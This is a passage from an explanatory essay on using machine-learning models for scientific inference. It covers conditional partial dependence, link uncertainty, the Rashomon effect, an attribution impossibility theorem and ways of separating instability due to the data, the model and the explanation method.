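Next, the analyst has to show that an ideal model could answer the question. This is not obvious here, because the network uses all the features and the question mentions only one. The link is the tower rule of probability, by which the average of a whole group equals the weighted average of its subgroups' averages. If $X_{-p}$ stands for all the other features, then

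$$\mathbb E[Y\mid X_p]=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathbb E[Y\mid X_p,X_{-p}]\mid X_p\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[m(X)\mid X_p\bigr]$$

Suppose that 60% of the students with a Portuguese grade of 12 study a lot and average 12 in mathematics, while the other 40% study little and average 9. The average for all students with that Portuguese grade is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 9 = 10.8. An ideal model supplies the 12 and the 9, but the analyst also needs the 60% and 40% shares to calculate the overall average.

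The third step is to design a description that performs this calculation on any model $\hat m$, whether ideal or not:

$$g(\hat m)(x_p)=\mathbb E\bigl[\hat m(X)\mid X_p=x_p\bigr]$$

The result is called a conditional partial dependence plot. An ordinary partial dependence plot uses the shares among all students rather than among those with a Portuguese grade of 12. If only 30% of all students study a lot, it would show 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.9, which is not the average for students with that Portuguese grade. Freiesleben and colleagues also require that a small change in the model change the description only slightly, so that a nearly ideal model gives a nearly correct description.

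Finally, the analyst estimates the description from a trained model and a limited amount of data. Freiesleben and colleagues wanted more cases at each Portuguese grade, so they made six copies of the data and shifted the Portuguese grades by one, two or three points up or down. They justify this by noting that students' performance varies from day to day and that teachers grade inconsistently. They then averaged the network's predictions at each grade. The expected mathematics grade seemed to depend on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17. However, very few students had a grade below 8, so they did not accept the flat part of the curve as a finding before estimating its uncertainty. That uncertainty also depends on how much the model would change with other training data.

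The same reasoning applies to conditional permutation importance, SAGE and conditional SHAP values, which can each estimate a quantity in the data-generating process. For the grades network, the 90% confidence interval for the conditional importance of the Portuguese grade was entirely above zero, which suggests that the grade adds information beyond the other features. Freiesleben and colleagues consider marginal versions of these methods unsuitable for scientific inference and complain that software often offers only those.

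### How close the model is to the ideal

Everything now depends on whether the trained model is close to the ideal one. A low test error is evidence that it is, but it does not measure the distance. Under squared error,

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-\hat m(X))^2\bigr]=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr]+\mathbb E\bigl[(m(X)-\hat m(X))^2\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is variation that no model could predict from these features, and the second is the model's distance from the ideal. The network's error of 8.9 is the sum of the two, but nobody knows how much each contributes. The network could be an excellent model of grades that are hard to predict or a mediocre model of grades that are easier to predict.

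Comparing the network's error with another model's helps only if both models use the same features. A linear regression on all the features had a test error of 12.4, so it is further from the ideal than the network is. The error of 16.0 is less informative because that regression used only the Portuguese grade. Even predicting the exact average mathematics grade for each Portuguese grade might not reduce that error much. The fall from 16.0 to 8.9 shows that more features and a more flexible model improve predictions, but not that the network gives a better answer to the educator's question, which concerns the Portuguese grade alone.

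There is better news about the description itself. When an analyst averages predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade, errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the averages use the correct shares, this gives

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(g(\hat m)(X_p)-Q(X_p))^2\bigr]\le\mathbb E\bigl[(\hat m(X)-m(X))^2\bigr]$$

So, averaged over real students, the curve is at least as close to the truth as the model is to the ideal model. An ordinary partial dependence plot doesn't have this guarantee, because it can involve extrapolation.

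But an average over students can hide large errors in grade ranges with few students. Suppose 5% of students have a Portuguese grade below 8 and the network's predictions for them are four points too high. These errors add only about 0.05 × 16 = 0.8 to the mean squared distance from the ideal. Shifting the grades does not solve this problem. It let Freiesleben and colleagues draw the curve at a grade of 3, which no student in the data had, but the curve's height there depends on predictions that cannot be checked against any real case.

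The data also limit which students the curve describes, because they come from two public schools in one region of Portugal in 2005 and 2006. Even a perfect model of those schools might describe students elsewhere poorly.

A more basic objection is that the educator doesn't need a neural network. To estimate the average mathematics grade for each Portuguese grade, the educator could group the students by Portuguese grade and average their mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that analysts can often estimate such quantities directly, and that methods designed for the purpose have done better in early comparisons. One such method is targeted learning, which corrects a flexible model's estimate of one chosen quantity. They recommend using a predictive model mainly for scientists who already have one and want additional insights with little extra work, or who have no access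 to the data behind it. Their earlier version gives a stronger reason. If the features are cheap to record but the outcome is expensive to measure or lies in the future, a model can predict the outcome for cases where it is unknown.

By itself, even a perfect curve would show only an association. The educator could not use it to determine whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve students' mathematics unless the causal conditions that Zhao and Hastie describe were also met.

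### Models that predict better because they are biased

Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, raises a different objection, that training for prediction can by design push a model away from the truth. Researchers commit the fallacy when they use a model optimised for prediction to explain a phenomenon without considering the trade-offs of that optimisation.

A model that predicts better can give a worse estimate of a real relationship because of the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is how far the average estimate over many samples is from the truth, and variance is how much the estimate changes from sample to sample. Suppose the true slope of a relationship is 1 and an unbiased estimate has a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 1. An analyst who halves every estimate will get 0.5 on average. The squared bias rises to 0.25, but the variance falls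 to 0.25, so the expected squared error is 0.5. The halved estimate is better for prediction, even though on average it is only half the true slope. Repeating the study with samples of the same size and averaging the results would not remove this bias.

Many learners do something similar through regularization, which shrinks coefficients towards zero. Removing some features completely, as the Lasso does, often improves predictions even if all of the features matter. A list of important features may therefore be short because of the regularization, even when many other features matter.

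Del Giudice gives an example from brain research. In 2019, Luo and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish men from women by the shape of the cerebral cortex. It was right 97% of the time, and they used its weights to name the regions where the main differences lie. But the classifier strongly favoured solutions that use few regions, so the weights would probably have pointed to a few regions even if the differences were widespread. Anderson and colleagues, whose models classified brains with 93% accuracy, avoided this problem by using the models only for classification and mapping the differences with a separate analysis.

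The objection is strongest for small samples, where regularization has the largest effect. Averaging predictions, as in the grades example, does not remove a bias that has the same direction for most students. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise that the setting with the best overall predictions may not give the best estimate of a particular relationship, and they point to statistical corrections for this problem.

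Del Giudice objects to very large models for a different reason. Models with more parameters than data points can sometimes both have low bias and predict well, but they are too complicated for anyone to understand directly. This is much less of a problem for Freiesleben and colleagues, because their method doesn't require anyone to understand the model's parts.

A conclusion reached through the fallacy can still be true. If only a few brain regions differed, a learning algorithm that favoured few regions would be more likely to find the right ones. Del Giudice recommends that researchers justify such assumptions or fit a second model designed for explanation and compare it with the first.

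Del Giudice also notes that a feature can be more useful for prediction merely because researchers measured it more precisely. This matters in the grades example because the educator asked about skills, while the estimand is about grades. If the Portuguese grade were language skill plus unrelated noise with the same variance as the skill, mathematics grades would rise only half as steeply with the Portuguese grade as with the skill. The network could describe the grades perfectly and still understate the relationship the educator asked about.

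### Evidence that links a model to the world

The tower rule shows that, for some questions, we can learn from a model whose parts have no meaning of their own. Some philosophers nevertheless doubt that machine-learning models can contribute more than predictions. Freiesleben and colleagues attribute this view to Daniela and Coryn Bailer-Jones and to Alisa Bokulich, who regard the parameters of such models as mere instruments without a meaning of their own. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* similarly stresses that these models, unlike other statistical models, contain no explicit representations of physical quantities. Both observations are true of the grades network, but they are objections to learning from a model only when the question requires its parts to have meaning.

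Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it models, rather than the model's complexity.

Sullivan starts with a simple model that the economist Thomas Schelling could run with coins on a checkerboard. The coins are of two types, and a coin moves to an empty square if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. After enough moves the board is segregated, although no coin required a majority of its own type. The model showed that mild preferences could produce segregated neighbourhoods, but not that they had done so in any real city. Evidence that such preferences play a part came only years later, from studies of real people, and knowing the path of every coin would not have provided it.

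Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque.

| What the network predicts | Evidence that links it to the phenomenon | What scientists can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, from photographs of moles | Strong. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer | Which visible signs justify a biopsy, at least for the mostly white patients in the data |
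| Future diseases, from medical records ("deep patient") | Partial. The predictions depend in part on which tests doctors chose to order | Correlations that are worth investigating |
| Sexual orientation, from dating-site photographs | Weak. The network relies partly on grooming and on how people pose | That such photographs contain information about orientation, but not where orientation comes from |

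With five photographs of each person, the third network, by Wang and Kosinski, could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83%. The researchers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. Sullivan objects that grooming and conventions for profile pictures have nothing to do with those hormones.

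An ideal version of the network would give the exact probability of each orientation for every photograph of this kind. With Freiesleben and colleagues' procedure, a suitable description of the network could estimate real associations between facial features and orientation among the site's users. The procedure can't establish whether those associations have anything to do with hormones. That requires evidence from outside the model, which is the link Sullivan has in mind.

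Buijsman sides with critics who argue that poor knowledge of a model does limit what scientists can learn with it. One of their objections is to Sullivan's analogy of a climate scientist who can use a program to calculate factorials without knowing how it works. The scientist, they argue, knows what a factorial is, whereas nobody has a short description of the function that a neural network computes. Sullivan anticipates this objection, noting that researchers know how they trained the network and can use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. But a saliency map describes the network's behaviour for one image and may be a poor guide to its behaviour for the next.

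The critics also argue that link uncertainty and ignorance of the model are hard to separate, and the example of the face network supports their argument. Someone had to find out which features the network used, and that it relied on grooming, before anyone could say that the link to hormones was weak. Sullivan is right that scientists don't need a complete account of a network's inner workings, but they need to know at least which features its predictions depend on.

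In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan replies to other critics, accepting that machine-learning models start from data rather than from a theory but still counting them among the models that can provide understanding. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that a demand for full transparency may be stricter than the standards for other science, since conclusions drawn from data can always turn out to be wrong. This is a good reason not to reject opaque models altogether, but it does not make any particular conclusion more likely.

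### Looking for real things inside a network

Some researchers hope that the parts of a network have meaning. To predict well, a network might have to learn the same concepts that people use, with early layers detecting edges and later ones detecting shapes and whole objects. If so, a scientist could examine a successful model and find representations of real things.

Freiesleben and colleagues call the analysis of single elements "a hopeless enterprise" for scientific inference. Nothing in ordinary training forces one unit to stand for one thing. Dropout, a common technique that switches off random units during training, even discourages it, because the network cannot rely on any single unit. In one image network, the same unit responded strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A concept can also activate many units at once. Most importantly, when researchers change a unit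 that seems to represent a concept, the prediction generally does not change as it would if the unit did represent that concept.

This evidence comes mostly from image networks, and there are exceptions. The earlier version of the paper mentions networks that generate images, where changes to individual units have been linked to changes in the corresponding concepts in the picture. The objection also applies less directly to features spread over many units. Researchers now look for such features with tools such as sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They have applied these tools to protein and DNA sequence models as well as language models.

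The procedure that Freiesleben and colleagues propose requires a question about the model's inputs. A biologist studying a microscope image asks about cells, but the model's inputs are pixels, so the biologist's question has to be translated into one about pixels. Freiesleben and colleagues regard this translation as one of the most pressing problems in the field.

How much we can learn about the world from a feature inside a network depends on the kind of check the feature has passed. Suppose a feature in a protein model is active mainly at positions where proteins bind to metals. If these positions agree with a database of known binding sites, the network has probably picked up something real, though already known. But a search may cover thousands of features, and some may match by chance. If each of 10,000 features had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching the database by accident, about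 ten would do so. Biologists should therefore check the match again on proteins that weren't used in the search.

Changing the feature inside the network and watching the predictions would show whether the network uses the feature, but that is still a claim about the model. To learn about proteins, a biologist could pick a position where the feature is active but no database lists a binding site, alter that position in a real protein, and measure whether the protein still binds the metal. If it didn't, the biologist would still need to check the protein's overall shape, which the alteration might have damaged.

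A successful experiment would support a claim about that protein. To show that such features are a good guide to unknown binding sites in general, biologists would have to test many of the proposed positions, including those that look unpromising. They would also have to compare the success rate with that of positions chosen by a simpler method, such as similarity to known binding sites.

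## Equally accurate models that give different explanations

Many models can predict the same outcome about equally well while using the features quite differently. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. An analyst who explains only one model can't tell whether an equally accurate one would have led to a different conclusion.

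In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict who would default on a loan, using 23 features from the credit-scoring company FICO. The last three columns of the table show permutation importance as a ratio. A value of 1.18 means shuffling the feature raises the model's error by 18%, and 1.00 means shuffling leaves the error unchanged.

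| Model | Test accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last 6 months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The models' accuracies differ by less than the margins of error, but three different features each rank first in at least one row. Use of revolving credit is by far the most important feature in the logistic regression but has no importance in the additive risk model.

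### The range of importance across good models

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose describing all the good models together. They define the Rashomon set as every model in a chosen class $\mathcal F$ whose expected error is at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$ above that of a reference model:

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(Y,f(X))]\le\mathbb E[L(Y,f_{\text{ref}}(X))]+\epsilon\bigr\}$$

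Model class reliance is the lowest and highest importance that a feature has in this set:

$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}(f)\Bigr]$$

Here MR is permutation importance, which Fisher and colleagues usually express as a ratio. No good model relies much on the feature if the upper end is low, and every good model relies on it if the lower end is high.

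A small example shows how wide the range can be. Suppose that

$$Y=\tfrac12(X_1+X_2)+e$$

where the noise $e$ has a variance of 1, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.98. A model that gives $X_1$ a weight of $w$ and $X_2$ a weight of $1-w$ has a mean squared error of

$$1+(w-\tfrac12)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_1-X_2)=1+0.04\,(w-\tfrac12)^2$$

The best model has equal weights and an error of 1.00. Putting all the weight on one feature raises the error only to 1.01. The table gives permutation importance as the rise in error.

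| Model | Mean squared error | Importance of $X_1$ | Importance of $X_2$ | Importance of the pair, shuffled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1.01 | 1.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| $\tfrac12X_1+\tfrac12X_2$ | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.98 |
| $X_2$ | 1.01 | 0 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, the model class reliance of each feature among linear models ranges from about 0 to about 1.98, so a feature can have no importance in one good model and all the importance in another. An analyst would need about 1,600 test cases for the difference in error between the equal-weights model and a one-feature model to reach twice its standard error. No test on data from this process could tell the two one-feature models apart, because their expected errors are identical.

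Ignoring a feature increases the error by such a small proportion partly because of the noise. If $e$ had a variance of 0.01, the same change in weights would double the error, from 0.01 to 0.02. Rudin and colleagues also name noise in the outcome as one cause of the Rashomon effect, which may be why the effect is common in data on health, lending and criminal justice.

The last column of the table shows that shuffling both features together, so that each case's two values stay paired, raises the error by 1.98 whatever the weights are. The pair is therefore equally important in all the good models, and only the division of that importance between the two features varies. Conditional permutation importance also varies far less, from 0 to 0.04, because each feature adds little once the other is known.

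Giving each feature its own importance range doesn't show this trade-off. Someone who learned only that each feature's importance can be zero might delete both columns, which would raise the error from 1.00 to 1.99. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids this mistake by recording the importance of all the features in each good model, so each model becomes a point in a cloud. In the example, the points with low importance for $X_1$ all have high importance for $X_2$.

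A range can also support a cautious claim about the world. If at least one model in the set relies on a feature exactly as much as the ideal model does, the range must contain the right value. Fisher and colleagues tested this by fitting linear models to outcomes with increasingly curved relationships to the features. Up to a moderate curvature, confidence intervals based on model class reliance contained the true importance as often as intended. Ordinary intervals had begun to fail by that point, but the intervals based on model class reliance were two to four times as wide. With stronger curvature both kinds failed, and larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

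Fisher and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Outsiders could not inspect the tool, but its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, were public. The researchers calculated how heavily any model that predicted those scores well could rely on race and sex, and concluded that these features and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one good model in the class they studied relied on race and sex to the same degree as COMPAS.

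### How many good models there are

Researchers can now list every good model, known together as the Rashomon set, for some simple classes such as small decision trees. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that this set can contain more than a trillion trees with just ten yes-or-no features and a maximum depth of four levels. Their algorithm lists trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop after the best thousand.

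The number of near-optimal trees reported in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) ranges from one for the Bank dataset, through 4,800 for Churn, to more than 3.5 million for Jannis. The count alone doesn't show whether explanations differ. Thousands of trees may vary only in a minor branch, and even where there is only one tree, another class of model or a looser tolerance may give a different explanation. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched several model classes at once and found that feature importance can vary substantially between them. They question the common practice of interpreting data through a single class.

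The problem is familiar in genetics, where many genes have correlated activity. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity pick out different genes, and argues that the settings an analyst tries during training influence which genes are reported.

### The impossibility theorem

Most applied papers report a ranking of features rather than a range. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can have three desirable properties at once if models order two features differently.

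- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher importance in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the learner might return.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties.

The theorem has one premise, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, there are models $f$ and $f'$ with opposite orders. If $\varphi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, this means

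$$\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)\quad\text{and}\quad\varphi_k(f')>\varphi_j(f')$$

Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it must rank one of $j$ and $k$ above the other. Suppose it ranks $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it also ranks $j$ above $k$ for $f'$. But $k$ has the higher importance in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ above $j$, which is a contradiction. If the ranking puts $k$ above $j$ instead, the same argument applies to $f$.

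The proof is short because one fixed order can't match two opposite ones. It doesn't involve SHAP, correlation or accuracy. It is harder to determine when good models order two features in opposite ways, and Caraker and colleagues need further assumptions to do so.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| No ranking is faithful, stable and complete | The Rashomon property |
| For any model that ranks one feature higher, an equally accurate model ranks the other higher | The two features are interchangeable in the data-generating process, and the class contains the model with their roles swapped |
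| Each order has a probability of one half | The features are interchangeable, and the learner treats them alike and never gives them exactly equal importance |
| Boosted trees favour one feature by a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation | Formulas for how often trees split on each feature, and importance proportional to the number of splits |
| Averaging over models produces exact ties | The same assumptions about splits, with one constant of proportionality for all models, and each feature dominating equally many models |

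The 0.98 example meets the assumptions for the second result. Swapping the features turns the model $X_1$ into the model $X_2$, which has the same error and the opposite ranking.

The probability of one half applies to someone who repeats the whole analysis with new data as well as a new seed. In any one dataset, chance makes one of the two features slightly more useful than the other, and a learner may rely more on that feature with almost every seed. The paper's description of the ranking as a coin flip between seeds therefore does not hold in general.

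Caraker and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The check exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions, which they fixed. The theorems follow from the remaining assumptions, but a proof checker can't establish that real learners satisfy those assumptions.

### Boosted trees, the Lasso and random forests

Learning algorithms differ in how unevenly they divide importance between two equally useful features. In boosting, later trees build on earlier ones, so once the first tree has split on $X_1$, much of what $X_2$ could contribute is already in the model. If the features have correlation $\rho$, only a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the variance of $X_2$ is unrelated to $X_1$. The predicted ratio of $X_1$'s importance to $X_2$'s is therefore $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9.

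The measured imbalance was much smaller. At the same correlation, trees with a single split used the favoured feature 2.0 times as often as the others, compared with 1.3 times for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 times for trees of depth 6. A tree with one split captures only part of a feature's information, and a corrected formula that allows for this fits the single-split trees fairly well. Caraker and colleagues describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions.

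For the Lasso, they give a ratio of infinity at any positive correlation because they assume it keeps exactly one feature from a correlated group. That assumption is too strong. With unlimited data, a Lasso in the 0.98 example would give both features the same weight, or drop both if the penalty were large enough. In small samples, it tends to keep only one because chance makes that feature look better.

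The trees in a random forest don't build on each other, so neither feature gains a lasting advantage from being chosen first. By an informal argument, the ratio is $1+O(1/\sqrt T)$ for a forest of $T$ trees, which approaches 1 as the forest grows. Caraker and colleagues did not test this prediction. Even if it is right, a complete ranking has to put one feature first, however small the gap. A bar chart of the importance values would at least show that the gap is small.

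### How often rankings change

Correlation between two features doesn't by itself make their importance ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted models on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of cell size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order changed in 48% of comparisons between models. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order changed in only 2%, because one is clearly more important than the other. In a set of loan records, none of the three correlated pairs had an unstable order.

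Two of the paper's tables conflict, so it is unclear how close in importance two features must be for their order to flip often. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and the other gives zero.

To find out how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 77 public datasets. They trained 20 boosted models on each, using different seeds, and compared the importance of the two features in every pair whose correlation was above 0.5 in absolute value. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one such pair, the less common order of importance appeared in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 77%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

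Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a conservative lower bound because the survey could easily miss an unstable pair. They give its power to detect a true flip rate of 10% as 32% in some places and about 60% in others. If one order truly occurs in 10% of models, there is a 32% chance that it will appear in at least three of 20 models and a 61% chance that it will appear in at least two. Since the survey required more than 10%, or at least three models, 32% is the relevant figure.

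But chance can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. A pair with a true rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of crossing the threshold, so a dataset with dozens of such pairs could easily contain one that does. This probably explains part of the steep rise with the number of features. The survey also covers only benchmark datasets and one learner. It shows that many datasets contain at least one doubtful pair, not that 68% of published rankings are wrong.

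*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes neural networks trained with five different seeds on data from each of several online courses. The models did not differ detectably in accuracy, but the importance of individual features varied considerably.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model for each task, each with a different seed. They kept only copies with statistically indistinguishable accuracy and used only texts that all of these copies classified the same way. They then scored how much each word contributed to the classification and measured how well each copy's scores correlated with the average of the other copies' scores.

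In the simplest task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the explanations were almost identical across copies of the model. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. Accuracy stayed perfect, but the correlation between the copies' explanations for that class fell to around 0.7. The explanation method can assign scores only to words in the text, so it cannot show that a missing word was decisive. On real texts, explanations were more stable for sorting scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for separating news articles from opinion pieces. They suggest this is because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies.

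Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned the language model DistilBERT on film reviews with five random seeds and ranked words by how much attention the model gave them. Of the neighbouring word pairs they checked, 14.5% were unstable. When they added random noise to the model's weights instead of retraining it, the figure was 88%. That noise changed the weights far more than fine-tuning does, so 14.5% is the better estimate of instability under retraining. The researchers present these results as suggestive because their theorem doesn't formally cover attention.

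### Averaging over models and reporting ties

Since no ranking can have all three properties, an analyst has to give one up. Caraker and colleagues recommend giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages these values across the models. Features that remain indistinguishable are ranked as tied. The analyst can keep using the same model for the actual predictions.

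Averaging over $M$ independent models divides the variance of the importance estimates by $M$. Suppose the importance of two features differs by $\Delta$ on average, and this difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between models. The average then puts the features in the wrong order with a probability of about

$$\Phi\bigl(-\Delta\sqrt M/\sigma\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Reducing this probability to 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models. If $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, 11 models are enough.

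For the perimeter and area of breast tumour cells, the formula requires about 120 models. Averages over 25 models still disagreed about the order 30% of the time. The paper reports no disagreement between averages over 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so those averages probably all used the same models.

If two features are exactly equal in importance, their averages come closer together as an analyst averages more scores, but one is still slightly higher by chance. The analyst therefore needs a rule for declaring a tie, such as a statistical test of the difference.

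Averaging explanations across models discards information about the individual model, which is a serious loss for anyone that model affects. In a simulated lending process, Caraker and colleagues found that 43% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender consulted. Averaging gives each applicant one stable reason, but that reason may be a feature hardly used by the model that rejected them. Averages are more useful to a scientist who wants to know what models of this kind generally learn from the data.

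Even for the scientist, the averages depend on the learner. In the 0.98 example, suppose a learner put all the weight on one feature each time and chose each feature equally often. Both features would then have an average permutation importance of 0.99. The averages would be correct in ranking the features equally, but they would be about twice as high as they should be, since each feature has an importance of 0.50 in the best model.

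Conditional SHAP values avoid much of this problem without any averaging. For the model that uses only $X_1$, the average absolute marginal values are 0.80 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, while the conditional values are 0.42 and 0.39. Caraker and colleagues prove that the theorem also applies to conditional values if the features are interchangeable. Their experiment on this point provides no evidence about conditional values, because it used the SHAP software's "interventional" mode, which uses marginal fill-in. In our example, the order of the conditional values does still reverse for the model that uses only $X_2$, but a reader who saw 0.42 and 0.39 would be much less likely to conclude that one feature matters and the other doesn't.

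An analyst can also report a range instead of a ranking, but *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) warns that small changes in the data can change these ranges.

### A fault of modelling or a limit of the data

Caraker and colleagues call this kind of instability "a mathematical inevitability" rather than an engineering fault. Rudin and colleagues see it mainly as an opportunity, because people can choose a simpler or fairer model from the Rashomon set without losing accuracy. Fisher and colleagues intend their range to reflect the prediction problem rather than one analyst's choices.

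Nothing in the data distinguishes exact copies, such as the telephone company's two complaints columns. Choosing between them requires knowledge from outside the dataset, such as which system recorded the complaint first.

If the features are only near-copies, the right weights exist and can be found with more data. In the 0.98 example, the standard error of each weight in an ordinary regression is about 0.5 with 100 cases, so the regression could easily give one feature all the weight and the other none. With 10,000 cases the standard error is about 0.05, and both weights will almost certainly be close to one half. Which weight is larger will still vary from sample to sample, but this won't mislead anyone who looks at the sizes of the weights, because the features are equally important.

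Some disagreement comes from the modelling. If two features are equally useful and a learning algorithm uses only one, the model shows a difference between them that doesn't exist in the process being modelled. This may not affect predictions, but it is a fault if someone wants to know how the features relate to the outcome. The Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated features, largely avoided this problem in Chen and colleagues' gene experiment.

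How serious the problem is also depends on what someone wants to know. There is one correct answer to whether $X_1$ is associated with the outcome, and one to whether it adds information beyond $X_2$, however many good models there are. A biologist who only wants to know whether a gene is associated with a disease need not worry that half of the good models ignore the gene.

Even complete agreement among good models would not prove that their shared explanation is causal. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) treats unobserved confounding as a problem in addition to the Rashomon effect, because a set of models built from the measured features can't reveal unmeasured confounders.

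Researchers can sometimes reduce the ambiguity by collecting different data. The 0.98 example is hard because $X_1$ and $X_2$ almost always have similar values. If an experimenter could vary them independently, using only one feature would raise the error from 1.00 to 1.50 instead of 1.01, and detecting the difference would take about 40 test cases instead of 1,600.

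## Telling apart instability from the data, the model and the explanation method

An explanation may change from one analysis to the next because of the data, the random choices in training, or the explanation method itself. Each cause needs a different remedy, since running the explanation method more often won't resolve disagreement between models, nor will training more models make up for a dataset that is too small. An analyst can measure how much each source contributes by repeating each step separately.

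### Splitting the variance into three parts

The analyst resamples the original dataset many times, trains several models with different seeds on each resampled dataset, and runs the explanation method several times on each model. The usual way to resample is the bootstrap, which draws cases with replacement until the new dataset is as large as the original, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. The variation between these datasets approximates the variation between fresh samples from the data-generating process.

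If $\hat\phi$ is a feature's importance in one run, $D$ is the dataset and $s$ is the training seed, the total variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb E[\hat\phi\mid D]\bigr)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb E[\hat\phi\mid D,s]\mid D)\bigr]}_{\text{training}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi\mid D,s)\bigr]}_{\text{explanation method}}$$

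The instability due to the data is the variance between datasets after averaging over training seeds and runs of the explanation method. The instability due to training is the variance between models trained on the same dataset, after averaging over those runs. The instability due to the explanation method is the variance between its runs on the same model.

Suppose that for the importance of complaints at the telephone company, these parts are 0.006, 0.003 and 0.001. A single run on a single model then has a variance of 0.010, which is a standard deviation of 0.10. If the company trains $S$ models on its one dataset and runs the explanation method $R$ times on each, the average has a variance of

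$$0.006+\frac{0.003}{S}+\frac{0.001}{S\,R}$$

| What the company averages over | Data | Training | Explanation method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one run | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| One model, ten runs | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.0091 |
| Ten models, one run each | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 |
| Ten models, ten runs each | 0.006 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 0.0063 |

Ten models with one run each lower the variance to 0.0064, and the 90 extra runs in the last row hardly change it. Even with unlimited models, the 0.006 that comes from the data would remain, and only more data can reduce it. If this part is inversely proportional to the number of customers, as it is for many estimates, data on four times as many customers would lower it to 0.0015.

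The analyst can usually reduce instability most by working on its largest source. If that is the explanation method, the analyst can run the method more times, give it more cases from which to fill in absent features, or use an exact calculation where one exists. If it is training, the analyst can average over seeds or choose a learner that spreads weight over correlated features. If it is the data, the analyst must either collect more cases or make a weaker claim.

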